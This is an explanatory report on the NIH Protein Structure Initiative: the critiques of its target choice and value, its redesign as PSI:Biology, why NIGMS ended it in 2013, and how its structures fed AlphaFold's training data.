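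NIGMS's panel reported in December. In the first part of its report, it judged the centres against the goals NIGMS had set for them and was mostly positive. It found that the pipelines worked, that the centres were producing novel structures at a commendable rate, and that the methods were worth continued support. In the second part, it judged the goals themselves and called the ideas behind them "seriously flawed". It concluded that most of the structures had little to do with known biology and that the large centres were not cost-effective for biomedical research, given their share of the national budget for structural work. It advised NIGMS not to continue the PSI in its present form.

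The PSI's own advisory committee met that same month and was much more positive. According to NIGMS's *Joint Meeting of the Research Center Directors and the PSI Advisory Committee* (2007), the committee was highly impressed with the large centres, thought they had chosen good targets and wanted "fine tuning" at most. The two groups had largely the same facts, but the committee mainly considered how well the centres were covering protein families, while the panel also had to consider whether covering them was worth the money.

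Berg answered the panel in a message that NIGMS posted above the report. Several PSI scientists also replied, and their best answers addressed the panel's first objection.

### A goal with no end point

The 1998 planners wanted a catalogue of folds, and the panel thought it was nearly complete. But scientists could not agree on exactly what counted as a fold, and the PSI had since turned to protein families, with 30% sequence identity as the dividing line. The number of families kept rising as other researchers sequenced more genomes. The panel used a recent analysis of more than ten million sequences to estimate how far the programme had got.

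- The sequences fell into about 300,000 clusters.
- About 10,000 of the clusters, or 3.3%, included a protein with a known structure. The panel called this a crude estimate.
- The PSI had supplied about 15% of those 10,000, which is 1,500 clusters.
- The PSI had therefore closed 1,500/300,000 of the gap, or 0.5%. (The panel wrote "less than 1%".)

At 135 structures a year each, the four large centres would have needed more than 500 years to cover the other 290,000 clusters, even if every structure had come from a new cluster. The number of clusters was also growing almost in proportion to the number of sequences.

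Berg did not dispute the growth. He replied that most of the new families had only one or a few known members, and that most new sequences fell into families biologists already knew. The PSI was aiming at the large families. Gaetano Montelione, one of the centre leaders, made the same argument in a written response in February 2008, which *Science* quoted. He wrote that the first structure from a very large family gave modellers information about a great many proteins at once.

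Suppose ten protein families have 1,000 members each and another 1,000 families have one member each. A programme that solves one structure in each of the ten large families has covered 1% of the families but 91% of the proteins.

The real difference was smaller but in the same direction. Nair and colleagues took the 5.7 million sequences in a standard database in February 2008 and worked out how many could have been modelled, at least in part, at earlier dates. The share rose from about 22% to about 45% during the PSI. PSI structures were the first usable templates for 319,000 of these proteins, which is just over a fifth of the increase and 5.6% of the database. The 5.6% is about ten times the panel's figure of 0.5%, but it is a generous measure, because a match of 50 amino acids was enough for a protein to count. PSI structures made it possible for the first time to model 3.5% of all the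 amino acids in the database.

Nair and colleagues also estimated how long the rest would take. They considered about 20% of all amino acids out of reach, mostly because these belonged to complex membrane proteins, stretches with no fixed shape, or short segments between domains. Coverage stood at about 40% and was rising by about 2.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, laboratories worldwide would need another 16 years to reach the maximum of about 80%.

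They admitted that this was optimistic. The centres had already worked on most of the largest families they could handle, and each new structure allowed fewer new proteins to be modelled than before. The estimate applied only to sequences known in February 2008, so it left out the growth in sequences that worried the panel. Nair and colleagues expected much of that growth to fall into families already covered, but wrote that the uncovered part was still growing.

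The best evidence on growth came from Levitt, a member of the panel, who presented data at a workshop in July 2008 showing that the number of single-domain protein families had almost stopped increasing. The published version, *Nature of the protein universe* (Levitt, 2009), found that nearly all the growth came from new combinations of existing domains. Modellers already had structures for a quarter of the single-domain families, and could build at least a partial model for more than 70% of all sequences.

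This considerably weakens the panel's first objection. Finding a structure for each common type of domain was a job with an end, though a distant one. But the panel was still right if the aim was the structure of most whole proteins, as the PSI's official goal implied. A modeller with structures for two domains does not necessarily know how they fit together in one chain, a problem the panel had singled out as especially hard.

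The target also grew for the large families. Some turned out to have more than 10,000 members, and the PSI's advisers thought one structure was too few for a family that size, so they supported solving several. That was sensible if the models were to be good, but it meant solving more structures for families that the programme could already have counted as covered.

### How good were the models?

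All these coverage figures matter only if a model built from a related protein is useful, and the panel seriously doubted that it was. With a template only 30% identical to the protein of interest, a modeller could often get the overall fold right, but could not reliably predict how the protein changed shape, how it bound other molecules, or what any parts missing from the template looked like.

The panel said that drug design requires a much closer match, because below about 80% sequence identity even the active sites of related proteins differ in detail. The active site is the part of an enzyme where the chemical reaction happens, and drugs often bind there. Proteins are also flexible, so a chemist usually needs the structure of the actual target, or something very close to it, in the right state. The panel found that PSI structures had made little difference to drug development, which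 it thought unsurprising for a programme that selected for novel sequences.

*An idea whose time has gone* (Petsko, 2007) gives an example in which even a good experimental structure of the right protein was no help. The leukaemia drug Gleevec blocks an enzyme by binding to its closed form, but the only structure available while Novartis was developing the drug was of the open form.

The panel also complained that the thousands of new structures had not made modelling methods much more accurate. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland Biotechnology Institute, called this "a complete red herring". He told *Science* that the PSI had set out to let modellers use existing methods on many more proteins, which it had done, and that it had never promised better methods.

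Moult was right about the stated goals, since none of the three official goals of PSI-2 mentions the accuracy of models. But his answer deals only with the complaint about methods. The plan was for each structure to be useful mainly through the models built on it, so poor models would make the structures less valuable whether or not anyone had promised better models. The panel thought NIGMS had neglected modelling, since it had spent only a small fraction as much on modelling research as on solving structures. Even Andrej Sali, who supported the PSI, said that the money for modelling had been "a little slow" to arrive.

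Methods for predicting protein structures were also improving. Moult ran CASP, a contest held every two years in which modellers predict protein structures before seeing the experimental results. He said that 60% of the models were close enough to be informative in 2002, and 80% in 2006. He thought the PSI had contributed significantly to this improvement but did not give it all the credit. According to Berg, the PSI also supplied most of the structures that CASP used.

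Berg's main reply was that how accurate a model must be depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know whether a particular chemical bond forms needs a very accurate model. One who wants to know whether a disease mutation lies on the protein's surface or deep inside may need only the rough fold.

Researchers at the July 2008 workshop collected examples of models that had been useful. *Outcome of a Workshop on Applications of Protein Models in Biomedical Research* (Schwede, Sali and colleagues, 2009) describes one project in which a team modelled about 100 relatives of an enzyme with a known structure. The team used a computer to test which molecules would fit each active site, and predicted that many of the relatives did a different job from the original enzyme. Experiments confirmed several of the predicted functions. Participants also heard that homology modelling had contributed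 to the design of about 11 of the 21 antibody drugs on the market in 2007.

That last figure is impressive, but it is weak evidence of the PSI's value. The three antibodies named as examples, Zenapax, Herceptin and Avastin, came from design work published between 1989 and 1997, before the programme existed. They show that a model can help make a drug when the template is close enough. But the PSI chose proteins with structures unlike any already solved, and most of the proteins modelled from them would be fairly distant relatives. The panel had the stronger case on drug design and detailed mechanism, but it gave too little weight to the simpler uses that Berg described.

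### What the structures revealed about function

The panel's most damaging criticism was that the structures were "by and large divorced from biological function". It acknowledged some successes, including one in which researchers used a PSI structure to work out what an uncharacterised enzyme acted on. But it thought these were far outweighed by the majority of structures, which had given almost no insight into what their proteins did.

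The panel attributed this partly to how little a structure reveals by itself. A gene's sequence is informative alone because it specifies a protein, but a protein's function depends on the complexes it joins, the small molecules it binds and the chemical tags it acquires. A structure of one isolated domain usually shows none of these. The panel therefore rejected the comparison with the Human Genome Project that the PSI's supporters liked to make. Smith told *Science* that biologists had seized on the genome data at once and nobody had needed to ask whether it was worthwhile.

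Berg replied that about 35% of PSI structures had a function established by experiment, and another 45% had one assigned by computer analysis. By this count, only a fifth had no assigned function.

The panel wanted to know how often a structure had told anyone something new about function, and Berg's percentages don't measure that. Berg did not say that the structures had revealed these functions, and in many cases biologists may have known them beforehand. The computed functions were also predictions. Petsko had warned that proteins less than about 50% identical often have different functions, and that a large catalogue of structures might simply spread more wrong labels through the databases.

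The PSI's own researchers published a better test two years later. In *Exploration of Uncharted Regions of the Protein Universe*, Jaroszewski, Li and colleagues (2009) examined 248 families for which PSI centres had solved the first structure. The Pfam database listed all of these families as having no known function, so most of what biologists could now infer about them was new. The researchers looked for published hypotheses about each family's function and, where they found none, tried to form one from the structure.

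| What the structure showed | Families | Families with a hypothesis about function |
|---|---|---|
| A known fold, with signs of common ancestry with a known family | 119 | 71 (60%) |
| A known fold, with no other sign of kinship | 62 | 20 (32%) |
| A new fold | 67 | 11 (16%) |
| All | 248 | 102 (41%) |

Structural evidence contributed to 96 of the 102 hypotheses. Getting leads on two out of five families whose functions had been completely unknown is a respectable result, and it is hard to reconcile with the panel's phrase "almost complete lack of insight". But these were only leads, and experimenters had tested very few of them. Some were also vague. For example, a protein with the fold of a methyltransferase probably attaches methyl groups to something, but the fold doesn't show to what. For the other 146 families, the researchers had no reliable hypothesis.

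The table also shows a problem with using novelty as a measure of value. Clues about function come from comparing a new structure with a protein somebody has already studied. A new fold has nothing to be compared with, so the most novel structures were the least likely to suggest what the protein did. They may have been more valuable for other purposes, such as studying evolution or completing the catalogue of folds. But that catalogue was filling up. More than half of the 248 structures dated from the last two years of the study, but those structures included only a fifth of the new folds.

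### Getting the structures to biologists

The PSI promptly deposited its structures in the PDB, where structural biologists and modellers could find them. But the panel pointed out that most other biologists never used the PDB and would not have known how to interpret an entry. They normally learned about a structure from a paper or talk in which a structural biologist explained what it meant.

The PSI had no way to provide that explanation at high volume. Krishna, Weekes and colleagues (2010), who worked at or with the JCSG, reported in *TOPSAN* that only 20% of almost 5,000 PSI structures had appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. As the centres worked faster, the share fell, to 5–10% for structures solved in the previous three years. The JCSG had deposited more than 1,000 structures but published just over 100 papers on them. The researchers said the centres had struggled to balance production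 schedules against follow-up studies and writing.

The PSI's shared resources came late. NIGMS set up the materials repository in September 2006, six years after the first awards. The repository was still closed when the panel met; it needed a legal agreement with each centre's institution before it could distribute anything, and had completed three. The panel said it could not evaluate the PSI's output of materials. The online knowledgebase, which was meant to bring together structures, models, protocols and annotations, opened in February 2008. The panel thought both should have existed from the start and feared that they would never catch up with the backlog.

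Berg replied that the centres had always had to make their information and materials available, and that "a variety of factors" had delayed the central resources. This was a weak defence, because the panel had looked for searchable lists of materials on the large centres' websites and found none. There was hardly any disagreement about this criticism. The PSI's advisory committee, though otherwise very pleased with the programme, had also been worried about access for some time.

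The JCSG's remedy was TOPSAN, a website where any registered user could add notes on a structure. It began in 2006, and by the panel's review it covered less than a quarter of the JCSG's structures. By May 2010 it had an analysis of every one, although half of all contributions were no longer than about 150 words. Sometimes this was enough to start a collaboration. Andrei Lomize, a specialist in membrane proteins, became interested in two JCSG structures of bacterial proteins that he might never have noticed without the site. He contacted a JCSG scientist he knew through earlier work on TOPSAN, and together with others they published a paper proposing that the proteins carry greasy molecules through water.

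Better communication would probably have made the structures that were relevant to somebody's research much more valuable, since many biologists did not know they existed. But it would not have interested biologists in proteins they had no questions about, and the panel also warned that use would ultimately depend on what the structures had to offer.

### Who chose, and who followed up

NIGMS had set up a committee on target selection at the start of PSI-2, partly to make the structures more relevant to biology. The panel noted that the committee had no cell biologists or geneticists. It was not surprised that the targets had little biological importance, since the committee thought in terms of folds and families and novel structures were the measure of success. The panel wanted leading pharmacologists, physiologists and others to help choose the targets.

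The panel also found that the centres had little incentive to follow up the important structures they did produce. A centre that spent six months studying how one interesting enzyme worked would have had fewer new structures to report that year. Several structures from the biomedical themes and from outside nominations had attracted wider interest, but many of them had little effect because nobody at the centre could take the work further. The panel worried that staff who handled one stage of a pipeline, with no biological question to answer, were not learning to be structural biologists.

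Two other facts in the panel's report suggest that NIH gave little weight to demand from biologists when it chose the centres for PSI-2. Only two of the pilot groups had received many requests for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry a cloned gene, and NIH dropped both. It also dropped the tuberculosis centre, which the panel singled out for its strong connection to biology. That centre had done badly on nearly every measure of novelty. But Terwilliger credited the consortium with two-thirds of the structures in the PDB from the tuberculosis bacterium, and said that drug researchers were using nine of them. He was not a neutral judge, but a count of new families would miss results of this kind.

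Berg's message didn't address the committee's membership or the lack of incentives. Other defenders conceded some points. Montelione agreed that any third phase had to prioritise closer links with biologists. Nair and colleagues described at length how well the PSI had done on coverage, but wrote that the programme should now treat coverage "as a means and not as an end".

### Does a structure have value on its own?

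A better committee would not have satisfied Petsko, who had doubted the approach since the 1999 workshop. NIGMS asked for his views during the assessment. In his column that July, he wrote that he wouldn't care if the PSI met its original goals, and that hardly anyone else should either.

Petsko mainly argued that a structure has value when it is part of a larger effort to understand what a protein does. A scientist who is already studying an enzyme knows which features of its structure to look at and has experiments ready to test ideas drawn from them. Solving structures outside any such effort, he wrote, "has no more intellectual content than does assembling a car".

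He also argued from supply and demand. When biologists had only a handful of structures, they learned something about proteins in general from each one. By 2007 the PDB held tens of thousands, so another one was worth little in itself.

There was some evidence for this. The amount of new modelling each structure made possible had been falling for eight years, even by the PSI's preferred measure. Among structural genomics structures, novel ones also attracted no more citations than the rest. But supply and demand works best for goods that can replace one another. A researcher who needed the first structure from a family of 5,000 proteins could not use a fiftieth structure of a well-known enzyme instead, even though each is one entry in the PDB.

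Some uses become more valuable as the archive grows. David Baker of the University of Washington was designing new proteins to block toxins and viruses. His program searched every structure in the PDB, including the PSI's, for shapes that would fit against a chosen target, and then refined the best matches. A protein's natural function didn't matter for this purpose, and a larger variety of shapes gave better starting points. Baker told *Science* that he didn't think anyone had anticipated this use. It is a counterexample to Petsko's claim that a structure needs a biological question of its own, although Baker was one user, and the benefit he described was still mostly in the future.

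European structural biologists published a direct rebuttal, *An idea whose time has come* (Banci, Baumeister, Heinemann and colleagues, 2007). They pointed out that the Human Genome Project had also had eminent critics at first. They gave examples of drug researchers who had used predicted structures, but conceded that structural genomics had not yet led to a drug in clinical use. They also found it hard to believe that Petsko had gained nothing from the new methods for making proteins and collecting data. He answered that he hadn't, because the advances mainly helped high-throughput work, which he did not do.

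The panel's findings on the methods mostly contradicted him. He had said the PSI "has not furnished many widely disseminated technologies or methods", but crystallographers were already widely using its software and automated equipment. The panel largely agreed with what he wrote in his column, that the bottlenecks in most good structural projects are biochemical and that the PSI was not solving most of them.

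The European group ended by proposing that the PSI adjust its aims to the needs of biologists. They wrote that their own project would measure success by biological impact rather than the number of structures. Petsko thanked them for making his point. He wrote that after all that time and money, the supporters of structural genomics still didn't know what it was good for. He called the disagreement philosophical, because the other side believed a large database of structures had great value, at least potentially, and he did not.

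Much of the dispute was about that potential value, which nobody could measure in 2008. Ian Wilson, the head of the JCSG, expected "very great" benefits within two or three years, including a better understanding of how protein families had evolved. Smith accepted that a structure was "a little bit of data" about a protein's function, but said it was less than people had hoped for. NIGMS had to decide on a third phase before anyone could know whether Wilson's forecast was right.

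## Why did the NIH end the programme?

When a new NIGMS director announced the end of the PSI in 2013, his reasons were mostly about how the institute should divide a tight budget. A panel had reported in 2007 that most of the programme's structures were irrelevant to known biology, but NIGMS kept the PSI going for more than seven years after that report. In 2010 it launched a third phase, redesigned to meet the criticism.

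### How the programme survived its critics

Jeremy Berg told *Science* in March 2008 that a third phase was "not a given". PSI-2 was due to end in July 2010. NIGMS would have to call for proposals in 2009 to avoid a funding gap, so it probably had to decide by the end of 2008.

That October, NIGMS gathered about thirty scientists and administrators in Bethesda. Some worked in PSI centres, and others had never been involved. According to NIGMS's *Report of the Future Structural Genomics Initiatives Meeting* (2008), they were to suggest what a third phase might do, while NIGMS staff and the advisory council would decide whether to have one. NIGMS also asked them not to focus on the balance between large coordinated programmes and ordinary grants, the issue on which Lorsch largely based his decision five years later.

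David Eisenberg, who chaired the meeting, reported unanimous agreement that the PSI had met many of its original goals. The participants were less keen on continuing the survey of protein families. Finishing it would have "the reward of completeness", but biomedical researchers seemed uninterested. The participants suggested other subjects, including complexes of several molecules, proteins from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) and membrane proteins, which made up nearly 30% of all proteins but less than 1% of known structures.

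Structures of complexes and eukaryotic proteins would be slower and more expensive to determine than those of the bacterial proteins on which the centres had built their pipelines. Eisenberg therefore warned that a simple count of structures would be the wrong measure for this work. By that count, a centre that switched to it would appear to be getting worse.

His summary also called the PSI's outreach to other scientists "a major failing". The participants agreed least about how to get the centres working on medically important problems without competing with laboratories already studying them.

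In January 2009, the PSI's own advisory committee, which had wanted "fine tuning" at most thirteen months earlier, agreed with the 2007 panel on the central point. In NIGMS's *Recommendations for the Future of the PSI* (2009), the committee called annual goals for the number of structures and the cost per structure "inappropriate" for any future call. It wanted the centres to choose proteins to answer biomedical questions, and independent reviewers to judge those questions.

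PSI-2 had devoted 70% of the large centres' effort to protein families. The committee proposed that this share go instead to problems submitted to an open competition, which anyone inside or outside the centres could enter. Each centre would keep about 15% of its effort for its own questions and about 15% for technology. Applicants could still propose to cover protein families, but they would have to explain what biologists would learn from that work. The committee wanted a separate call for proposals on membrane proteins, because it thought progress there depended on knowing each protein's function well and that the methods for mass-producing soluble proteins would not be enough.

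The committee recognised that its plan would worsen the competition between the centres and scientists with ordinary grants, because the centres would work more on biologically important proteins. Few people had wanted the structures of the PSI's old targets, but this had at least limited the competition.

NIGMS renewed the PSI even though it was already willing to end large programmes. In September 2009 it had announced that it would not reissue the call for its "glue grants", which supported big teams working on complex problems (NIGMS, 2010).

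### What changed in PSI:Biology

NIH told applicants that the third phase, PSI:Biology, was a "significant shift" in focus, and invited biologists to form partnerships with structural researchers. The partners chose proteins together and studied their functions during the structural work, instead of leaving the functional studies to others afterwards. Four centres continued high-throughput work, now on proteins that biologists considered important, and other centres specialised in membrane proteins.

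NIGMS's *Annual Meeting of the PSI:Biology Network* (2012) lists talks on some of the new subjects, including how molecules move in and out of the cell nucleus, the proteins that seal neighbouring cells together, and the regulation of T cells, which are part of the immune system. These subjects had their own research communities, which was rarely true of the protein families that PSI-2 had targeted.

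Deciding how to measure success was harder. The network had a Goals and Metrics Committee, which reported at NIGMS's *Annual Meeting of the PSI:Biology Network* (2011). The programme's website still gave the number of structures, but it also showed how many came from humans and other groups of organisms, and listed publications, citations and the journals' combined impact.

### Scoring structures by what biologists knew

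*Quantification of the impact of PSI:Biology according to the annotations* (DePietro, Julfayev and McLaughlin, 2013) proposed another measure. Public databases such as UniProt attach notes, called annotations, to proteins, for example that a protein takes part in cell division or that a mutation in it causes a disease. The researchers counted the annotations for each protein with a solved structure and compared the averages for different groups. They assumed that a protein with more annotations had attracted more study and was therefore more relevant to biology.

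In most of the databases checked, PSI:Biology structures had more annotations than structures from the first two phases. They were also more often of human or other mammalian proteins.

The second comparison, a harder test, was between 117 structures from the partnerships and 5,613 that other US scientists had solved outside structural genomics. The researchers believed that ordinary grants had funded most of the 5,613. The table shows the average number of annotations per protein.

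| Type of annotation | Other US structures | Partnership structures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological processes the protein takes part in | 4.39 | 5.80 | 1.32 |
| Where it is in the cell | 1.89 | 1.77 | 0.93 |
| What it does at the molecular level | 1.96 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| Variants of its sequence | 0.37 | 0.74 | 2.01 |
| Links to disease | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.56 |
| Domains | 0.70 | 1.27 | 1.83 |
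| Small molecules it binds | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Chemical changes after the cell makes it | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.32 |

The eight ratios average 1.34, which the researchers described as about 30% more annotations per protein. The partnerships did better on five types of annotation and worse on three. Those three included molecular function and binding, which a structure is perhaps most likely to clarify. The researchers attributed the weaker results partly to the partnerships having chosen few enzymes.

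The statistical evidence for the overall difference is weaker than it appears in the study. The two tests gave p-values of 0.032 and 0.052, but the standard errors imply that both were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a difference in the partnerships' favour. Ordinary two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the study's threshold of 0.05. A separate count of notes about individual amino acids also showed a rate about 1.3 times higher for the partnerships, with a far smaller p-value.

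Even if the difference is real, it mostly reflects which proteins were chosen. A much-studied protein has many annotations before anyone solves its structure, and keeps them even if the structure is uninformative. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that PSI:Biology had moved towards proteins biologists cared about, as the critics had asked, but little evidence about what biologists learned from the structures.

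Scoring centres on annotations would also encourage them to choose well-known proteins, including some whose structures might add little, whereas the 30% rule for novelty had favoured obscure ones. DePietro and colleagues pointed out that some important proteins, such as newly designed ones, would score badly because nobody had studied them yet. They recommended using annotations alongside publications and the number of structures.

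Their paper came out on 21 October 2013, four weeks after NIGMS had announced that the programme would end.

### The 2013 decision

NIGMS had started planning a mid-course evaluation of PSI:Biology by December 2012, when it was on the agenda of the network's annual meeting. Jon Lorsch, a biochemist from Johns Hopkins, became director of NIGMS in August 2013. The council heard the results of the evaluation at its meeting on 19–20 September. Lorsch announced the decision to end the programme on 24 September, in a post collected under NIGMS's *Application and Funding Trends* (2016). NIGMS gives the evaluators' report the same date.

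According to Lorsch, the evaluators were impressed by the number and quality of the structures, and found that ordinary grants could not easily have produced some of the PSI's achievements, including some of its methods. But they concluded that the programme would at some point no longer justify "set-aside funding", meaning money that NIGMS reserves for one programme and closes to other applicants. They strongly recommended that NIGMS start planning the PSI's end and decide which of its resources to keep. NIGMS agreed to close the programme in its existing form when PSI:Biology finished in 2015.

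Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, which first ran in *Nature* that November, reported that an advisory council thought the PSI had been successful but had run its course. Lorsch's post gave a slightly different account, in which the evaluators made the recommendation and NIGMS consulted the council before accepting it.

Lorsch distinguished two kinds of large programme. Some provide resources that many scientists use, such as databases, synchrotrons and a repository of human cells, and usually need money indefinitely. Others open up a new area of research, and many at NIGMS thought these should end once scientists in that area could win ordinary grants. Lorsch raised the idea of giving new programmes a fixed limit of perhaps ten years, when the PSI was already in its fourteenth.

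If the PSI belonged to the second group, its success was a reason to stop, but its centre leaders saw it more as part of the first. Steven Almo, who led one of the centres, told *Nature* that "we have a unique resource" and that they were now able to apply it. His group was studying immune system proteins to find possible drugs and drug targets, and he was disappointed that NIGMS was closing the programme just as the new phase was becoming productive. His case was reasonable because partnerships that started in 2010 or later had had three years at most, and a structure can take longer than that to prove useful. But the evaluators had seen the work from those same three years and still recommended ending the programme.

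The other reason was money. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and NIGMS set up many of its large programmes, including the PSI, during those years. In the early 1990s NIGMS spent 99% of its grant budget on research that investigators proposed themselves. By January 2014 that share had fallen to 80%, and the rest went to calls for work on subjects NIGMS had chosen.

Meanwhile, ordinary grants, known as R01s, were getting harder to win. NIGMS funded 37–38% of applications from 2000 to 2003 but 21% in 2013, the lowest share in two decades. One cause was a 50% rise across the NIH in the number of investigators applying. Another was sequestration, automatic federal spending cuts that reduced NIGMS's budget by about 5% that year. Lorsch wrote in January 2014 that targeted programmes and investigators' own proposals "compete directly with each other", and that nobody could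 know where the next major advances would come from. He thought the best strategy was to support many scientists working on a wide range of questions.

### What else could the money buy?

The critics had argued since at least 2007 that the PSI's money would be better spent elsewhere. Petsko told *Nature* in 2013 that the same budget could have supported a few hundred individual investigators, each competing to work on specific structures. He thought they would probably have solved more relevant proteins.

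His number is plausible, if a little high. The PSI cost $68.1 million in the 2008 financial year, according to figures NIGMS gave the October meeting. An average NIGMS research grant cost $343,000 a year in 2004, so the PSI's 2008 budget would have covered about 200 grants of that size. The programme supported 97 principal investigators.

Berg had given *Science* a much less encouraging estimate in 2008. Structural biology received about 10% of NIGMS's budget, including 6.3% for traditional single-investigator grants. Berg expected that closing the PSI would raise the 6.3% only to about 6.7%, because the PSI's money would return to the institute's general pool. Structural biologists who had worked for the PSI would also be competing for those grants, and he thought the result could be "a pretty big negative" for the field.

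The two estimates are compatible:

- NIGMS's budget in 2008 was about $1.9 billion, so a rise of 0.4 percentage points was worth about $7.6 million.
- At $343,000 each, that would pay for 22 grants in structural biology.
- The other 180 or so would go to scientists in other fields.

Petsko's couple of hundred investigators could all have worked on protein structures only if NIGMS had reserved the money for them, and Berg had said it would not. So Berg was probably right that closing the PSI would hurt structural biologists as a group. But this is a weak argument for keeping it, because NIGMS was responsible for biomedical research as a whole, and 180 grants to geneticists, chemists and cell biologists might have been worth more. Berg made a similar point about large programmes in general in 2013, after he had left NIGMS, when he said that the NIH was there to improve the nation's health and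 was "not a jobs program for scientists".

The PSI's cost was also within the normal range for NIGMS. The institute divided its research grants into about 60 subject areas, each comparable in scope to the PSI, and typically spent between $17 million and $86 million on each. The PSI was near the top of that range but took only 3.5% of the institute's budget.

Closing the PSI could therefore improve other applicants' chances of funding only slightly. In 2014 NIGMS estimated that about 100 extra new grants would raise its success rate by just over two percentage points. Most grants lasted four years, so a budget that could support 200 at a time would pay for about 50 new ones each year and raise the success rate by roughly one point. NIGMS could have awarded all 200 in the first year, but that would have left almost none of the PSI's money for new grants in the next three. Lorsch said he wanted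 to avoid such a one-year spike.

The success rate for research project grants, which include R01s, rose from 19.9% in 2013 to 24.8% in 2014 and 29.6% in 2015. The American Society for Cell Biology credited Lorsch's decision to move money from large centres to individual investigators with significantly improving the R01 rate. The policy as a whole, which also cut other centres' budgets, may have had that effect, but the first increase came while the PSI was still running, and NIGMS attributed the second partly to a fall in applications.

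### Weighing the causes

Criticism of the PSI's targets greatly changed the programme. It led NIGMS's advisers to reject the number of structures solved as a goal, and led NIGMS to involve biologists in choosing proteins. The evidence that it directly caused the closure is much weaker, because NIGMS renewed the programme when the criticism was strongest and closed it after the targets had improved.

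Around the same time, the NIH was also cutting or reviewing large programmes that had nothing to do with protein families. In November 2013 NIGMS announced that its Pharmacogenomics Research Network, which studied how genes affect people's responses to drugs, would lose the protected budget that had brought it $404 million over 13 years. Lorsch said this was because the field had matured enough for its scientists to compete for ordinary grants. By September 2014 the institute was also evaluating its systems biology centres, according to NIGMS's *Update on the National Centers for Systems Biology Program* (2014). Another NIH institute, the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, had ended about 15 large projects since 2009 to free money for grant applicants.

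Budget cuts alone don't explain the decision either. NIGMS's budget began to recover in 2014, and its $140 million increase in 2016 was about twice the PSI's annual cost. The institute used its larger budget to expand support for fundamental research and did not revive the PSI.

Lorsch's preference for investigators' own ideas clearly mattered, but he did not start the evaluation, and the evaluators recommended closure. A director who favoured large centres might have found reasons to keep the programme, perhaps as a shared resource. Most likely, the budget forced NIGMS to choose between programmes, the evaluators gave it a reason to end this one, and Lorsch was inclined to agree with them.

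The influence of the old criticism on the decision is harder to judge. The PSI had few defenders outside structural biology, and Petsko was "thrilled" to see it go. If biologists had been using its structures every day, more of them would probably have objected, and the evaluators might have judged that it still deserved protected money. Lorsch's post did not mention low-value targets, but an institute announcing the end of a programme has little reason to repeat the harshest criticism of it. Lorsch wrote that council members had discussed the PSI's future at their September meeting, but NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, September 19-20, 2013* (2013) list no item on it in the open session, so the public minutes don't settle the matter.

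### What NIGMS kept

Lorsch set up two committees to decide what should outlast the programme. One was made up of structural biologists and researchers who used their results, and the other of NIH staff. They first met in December 2013. An April 2014 post archived with NIGMS's *Change in NIH Application Resubmission Policy* (2014) asked scientists which structural biology resources they most depended on, whether or not the PSI had paid for them.

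Leemor Joshua-Tor of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, one of the chairs, presented the committees' findings to the advisory council in January 2015. NIGMS's *Advisory Council Minutes, January 22-23, 2015* (2015) list Janet Smith, who had chaired the critical 2007 panel, among the special consultants present.

NIGMS continued to fund structural biology through ordinary grants, and said it would support new technology and access to important resources. The council had approved an initiative "of limited scope" for cryo-electron microscopy at the September 2013 meeting where members heard the PSI's evaluation. This method produces images of frozen molecules and needs no crystals. New detectors had greatly improved it, but they were expensive, so NIGMS planned to help groups of established laboratories provide access to them. The initiative was still a targeted programme, but it bought equipment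 for scientists to use on proteins they had chosen themselves.

Advisers to RCSB PDB (2013), the American group that helps run the Protein Data Bank, suggested absorbing the PSI's online knowledgebase into the archive and asking the NIH for new money to maintain it. The knowledgebase closed two years after the programme ended, but the structures remained in the PDB.

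## Did AI structure prediction prove the programme right?

The structures that the PSI deposited in the PDB later became training data for artificial intelligence. Google's AI company DeepMind used the archive to build AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. In November 2020 the second version, AlphaFold 2, came close to experimental accuracy in a blind test. DeepMind and a European partner released about 350,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had over 200 million online a year later (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*). An open-source atlas made with a newer program, ESMFold2, has since gone well beyond that number (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

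AlphaFold 2 largely achieved the PSI's official goal of making the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences, and much sooner than the PSI's own method could have. *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe* (Khafizov et al., 2014) projected that experiments and homology models would cover about 55% of the amino acids in known proteins within 15 years, by around 2029.

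PSI scientists have claimed some of the credit for AlphaFold. Whether they deserve it depends on how much the program needed their structures.

### How AlphaFold 2 learns

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and an alignment, a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins position by position. It can also use a related protein's solved structure as a template, but usually gains little from one.

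Most of the information comes from the alignment. Suppose the 20th and 90th amino acids in a chain touch when it folds. A mutation that makes the 20th bulkier may ruin the protein unless another mutation makes the 90th smaller. So across thousands of related proteins, the two positions tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution. This pattern suggests that the positions are close in space. One part of AlphaFold 2 extracts these patterns, and another turns them into coordinates.

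During training, the program predicts the structure of a protein in the PDB and adjusts itself to reduce the difference between its prediction and the experimental structure. DeepMind used structures released before 30 April 2018, along with the program's own confident predictions for about 350,000 sequences with no solved structure.

The PSI's planners intended each solved structure to serve as a template for modelling related proteins. AlphaFold 2 instead learned a general relationship between sequence alignments and structures, so a structure from one family could help it predict structures in unrelated families, including many with no solved member.

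AI structure predictors did need many sequences. One of the databases behind AlphaFold 2's alignments held about 2.2 billion, according to *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025). In 2007 NIGMS's panel had cited the rapid growth in new sequences as a reason the PSI would never finish, but that growth also made it possible to predict structures without finishing the PSI.

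### What the PSI contributed

The PSI's 6,920 structures were a small part of AlphaFold 2's training data. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), Carlos Outeiral, a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, writes that the PDB held about 140,000 structures in 2018. Mohnen and Gans give about 170,000 for the training set. The PSI's share was therefore 4–5%, and structural genomics programmes worldwide supplied 8–10%.

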